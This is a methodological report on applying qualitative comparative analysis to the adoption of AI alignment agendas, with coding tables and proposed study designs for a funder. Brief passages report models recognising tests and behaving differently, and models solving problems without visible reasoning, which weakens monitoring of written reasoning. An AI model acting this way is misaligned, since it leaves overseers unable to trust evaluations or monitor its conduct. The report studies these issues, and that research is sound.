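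Some interpretability tools need more resources than others. The translation tool needs two additional models, which start as copies of the one under study. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested a less resource-intensive approach that uses a model's individual neurons and needs no further training or labelled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than trained classifiers. These are useful measurements of particular tools, but they don't show how close anyone is to understanding a whole model.

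**Dangerous-capability evaluations** check whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. An outside group, now called METR, tested GPT-4 and Claude before their release. An April 2026 system card from Anthropic (a document describing a new model and its tests) still includes such evaluations. Because these tests don't change the model, they are fairly easy to adopt.

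The score for outside pressure depends on dates. Sixteen companies promised in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks with risk thresholds, and the European Union's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, both after GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Outside pressure may explain why evaluations became routine, but these commitments and rules came too late to explain the first evaluations.

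Progress in evaluations is also hard to judge from the number of tasks a model completes, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. According to the genealogy dataset, Opus 4.6 showed signs of recognising a test in 16% to 26% of benchmark transcripts and in fewer than 1% of transcripts from real use. One agenda's results therefore affect how reliable another's measurements are, which is a further reason not to treat the two as independent.

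**Debate.** Two models argue for different answers, and a judge decides between them. Proponents hope that true claims are easier to defend than false ones, even when the judge knows less than the debaters. OpenAI researchers proposed the idea in 2018. Researchers can measure whether judges reach the right answer on questions with known answers. The method seems to need a lot of resources because each question takes several rounds of argument, though nobody has established how much it would need in routine training.

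The 0 for adoption is provisional. It is based on the lack of a clear public announcement, which is weak evidence because developers do not disclose everything about training. The agenda is also still active, as the survey lists six outputs on debate in the year to November 2025.

**Agent foundations.** This agenda seeks mathematical accounts of basic ideas such as agency and decision-making. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that the agenda's share of AI safety papers fell from 17.6% in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. Part of that fall must reflect growth in the rest of the field, and the survey still found ten outputs in its latest year. MIRI, the agenda's original home, moved into communications and policy in 2024, but not because anyone had solved the problems or shown them to be unimportant. The agenda has not produced a method that a developer could use in a training run, so it arguably isn't a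 candidate for adoption.

### How a second coding changes the table

Another coder could reasonably use stricter rules. They might code a method as expensive if it needs a continuing supply of human judgements, and count progress as measurable only if outsiders designed a test for it. They might also require outside pressure to come before a method's first use, define the aim of interpretability as a full explanation of a model, and exclude agent foundations from the candidates.

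| Agenda | First coding | Second coding |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | `T*C*M*~P`, adopted | `T*~C*M*~P`, adopted |
| Constitution | `T*C*M*~P`, adopted | `T*C*~M*~P`, adopted |
| Interpretability | `T*C*M*~P`, adopted | `T*~C*~M*~P`, not adopted |
| Evaluations | `T*C*M*P`, adopted | `T*C*M*~P`, adopted |
| Debate | `T*~C*M*~P`, not adopted | No change |
| Agent foundations | `~T*~C*~M*~P`, not adopted | Left out |

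Only debate stays in the same row under both codings. In the first coding, three adopted agendas share a row and the table has no contradictions. In the second, those three are in separate rows, and human feedback shares a row with debate, which has the opposite outcome, so the table has a contradiction. A contradiction could also appear without any of the stricter rules if the first coder had judged debate to be cheap, because debate would then have shared a row with the three adopted agendas.

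If the researcher also leaves out debate because it is unfinished, interpretability is the only agenda without adoption in the second table, and its score is disputed. Even one yes-or-no question like this per agenda would give 64 possible tables.

None of these tables justifies a recipe, but the trial does reveal problems with the conditions. Five of the six agendas have close ties to a developer, partly because famous agendas tend to be the ones that developers took up or began. A larger study would need to include obscure agendas that started outside developers. It would also do better to use whether an agenda began inside a developer as the condition, since that is easier to determine than whether its ties were close.

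### Interpretability and its changing aim

Interpretability is the hardest of the six to score because its aim has changed. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team used to concentrate on fully understanding neural networks by dividing them into parts and describing how the parts interact. The team now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team had similarly announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards practical problems where it could measure progress.

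Lindsey reports that tools for translating internal activity into text have become the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production. They are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The score for adoption therefore depends on how much the researcher asks for:

| What counts as adoption | Score in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A developer used an interpretability tool to test a released model | 1 |
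| A developer runs monitors based on such tools in production | 1 |
| A developer relies on such tools as a primary line of defence | 0 |
| A developer has used a full explanation of a model | 0 |

All four definitions are reasonable, but they describe different achievements. A fuzzy score of 0.67 would show that adoption is partial, but to assign it, the researcher would still have to decide that interpretability is more in the set than out of it.

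Someone asking whether the original agenda succeeded should probably score it 0 or leave it out as unfinished, but someone asking whether interpretability research has produced anything developers use should score it 1. The change of direction does not prove that full explanation is impossible, since Lindsey gives several reasons for the change, including a growing need to investigate real misbehaviour.

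Splitting the agenda into two cases would give clearer scores. The survey already lists reverse-engineering and pragmatic interpretability separately, each with its own account of how it should help. Reverse-engineering would then score 0 and pragmatic interpretability 1. But the practical tools grew out of the more ambitious research, and often the same people did both. Scoring the two separately would hide the fact that the failed research may have made the successful tools possible.

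### Existing studies of AI governance

No one appears to have published a QCA of alignment agendas or AI safety organisations. The closest studies compare how governments deal with AI, and they have even fewer cases.

Sun and Chen (2025) asked in *Destined for Balance?* why some states govern AI centrally while others share the task with local governments, companies and other groups. They compared the United States, China, Germany, France, Singapore, India, Brazil and Russia on three fuzzy conditions: high income, strong AI research and development, and a high level of ethical risk. With a minimum consistency of 0.80, the recipe for a decentralised approach was high income and strong research. Raising the minimum to 0.85 added high ethical risk to the recipe and reduced its coverage from 0.77 to 0.53.

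In the published scores, Germany and Singapore are the only states in the truth-table row for high income, strong research and low ethical risk. Germany scores 0.69 for a decentralised approach but Singapore scores only 0.18, so one of the row's two members contradicts the recipe. The row's consistency works out at about 0.82, between the two minimums. Without that row, the recipe describes only the United States and China, and China is barely in the set of states with high ethical risk, at 0.53.

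Sun and Chen also found that high income was necessary for a decentralised approach, with a consistency of 0.96. But seven of their eight states count as high-income, so almost any outcome would pass that test.

A bigger concern is that the condition and the outcome overlap. The measure of decentralisation includes how many open AI models and datasets a state has produced, and the measure of research strength includes how many AI systems it has developed. A state with a large AI industry will tend to score highly on both. This may help explain why China scores as the most decentralised of the eight, ahead of the United States. A study of alignment agendas would have the same problem if it used joint projects with a developer as evidence of both close ties and adoption.

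Sun and Chen recommend a balanced approach, which they think can support innovation while protecting rights. That may be good advice, but their analysis explains which approach states chose, not how well it worked. Similarly, a study of which alignment agendas organisations adopt would not show a funder how well those agendas work.

Zhang and Khanam (2026), in *Rethinking AI Governance*, scored 72 policy documents from eight jurisdictions on six dimensions. They found that presenting AI as an opportunity for innovation, combined with substantial regulation, was consistently sufficient for high private investment in AI. No single dimension was necessary or sufficient. If each dimension were scored yes or no, eight jurisdictions could fill at most eight of the 64 possible combinations. The influence could also run the other way, since a government with a large AI industry has more to regulate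 and more reason to talk about innovation.

### Two designs for a funder

A funder could commission a study of twelve agendas using three conditions, or a study of about forty methods using five. Sensible conditions for the agendas would be low cost, measurable progress and outside pressure. The study of methods could add whether the researchers published working code and whether the method began at an AI developer.

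| | Twelve agendas | Forty methods |
|---|---|---|
| Possible combinations | 8 | 32 |
| Rows filled if coin tosses decided the conditions | About 6 | About 23 |
| Scores needed from each coder, including the outcome | 48 | 240 |
| Cases in the wrong row if 10% of condition scores are wrong | About 3 | About 16 |

Real cases cluster in a few combinations, so both studies would have more gaps than the table suggests. The gaps are most likely to be combinations where there is outside pressure but progress can't be measured, because regulators and customers tend to ask for things they can check. A funder would most like to see cases of these combinations, since they would show whether pressure works without measurement.

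If each score took an hour and two people scored every case, scoring would take 96 hours for the study of agendas and 480 for the study of methods. These figures are illustrative, and a disputed case such as interpretability could take days. With twelve agendas, the researcher could also interview people about each one and trace how it was adopted or why it was not, which would hardly be possible with forty methods.

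The larger study has clearer outcomes and would test its recipes better, but its forty methods are not forty independent cases. If they came from twelve agendas, and methods from the same agenda usually succeeded or failed together, the study would provide closer to twelve cases' worth of evidence. The researcher should limit the number of methods from each agenda and check the result by repeating the analysis with each agenda left out in turn.

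Developers adopt only a small share of the methods that researchers publish, so a random sample of 40 might contain only two or three adopted methods. The researcher would probably pick about 20 adopted methods and 20 others instead, which makes recipes look much more reliable than they are. Suppose eight adopted methods and two others fit a recipe, giving it a consistency of 0.8. If developers adopt only 5% of all published methods, each unadopted method in the sample represents 19 times as many published methods as each adopted one does. The recipe's consistency among all published methods would then be 8/(8 + 2 × 19), or about 0.17, so a funder who expected four out of five such methods to succeed would be far too optimistic.

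The study of twelve agendas could help a funder decide whether a neglected area needs money for research or someone to build a usable tool from existing results. The study of forty methods could help the funder set the terms of a grant, such as whether to require working code or to pay for a trial with a developer. Neither study could show which agenda will matter most for future systems.

For the agendas, the case histories would probably be more useful than the truth table, which would mainly keep the comparison orderly. The study of methods is a better use of QCA, provided the funder can afford careful scoring and developers will disclose which methods they use.

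If UK AISI is willing to wait, it could improve on both options by scoring the projects from its first 60 grants now, before anyone knows which methods developers will adopt. Hindsight could not then influence the scores, and the sample would automatically include the failures. But the results might not apply elsewhere because all the projects share a funder, and a three-year rule would delay the answer until at least 2029.

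### Recipes from the past and automated research

By 2029 researchers may develop and adopt methods very differently. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* describes developers starting to use AI to speed up AI development, and Anthropic's August 2026 risk report includes a revised threshold for automating AI research. A recipe based on methods from 2017 to 2025 mostly describes a period when people read the papers, wrote the code and ran the tests.

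Cost is the condition most likely to change in meaning over time. A method that once took an engineer months to build and test becomes cheap if AI agents can do the work in a day. A researcher who mixes old and new cases would have to score each method's cost by the standards of the year in which a developer could have adopted it.

Close ties to a developer might matter less, because its agents could try hundreds of published methods without anyone knowing the people behind them. Close ties might matter more if the useful experiments need access to unreleased models. Measurable progress would probably become more important, since automated research works best when a system can check its own results. That would favour methods with good scores, including some that improve the score without making models safer. This is all speculation, but it gives reasons to doubt that a recipe drawn from past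 cases will keep working.

A method can also become less useful after developers adopt it, because the models change. For example, developers monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. This monitoring would still score 1 for adoption, although it may now catch less misbehaviour.

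A researcher comparing forty methods could look for such changes by splitting the cases by date and checking whether a recipe from the older half correctly sorts the newer half. Twelve agendas are too few to split, but the researcher could still write down what each recipe predicts for unfinished agendas and check the predictions when the outcomes are known.
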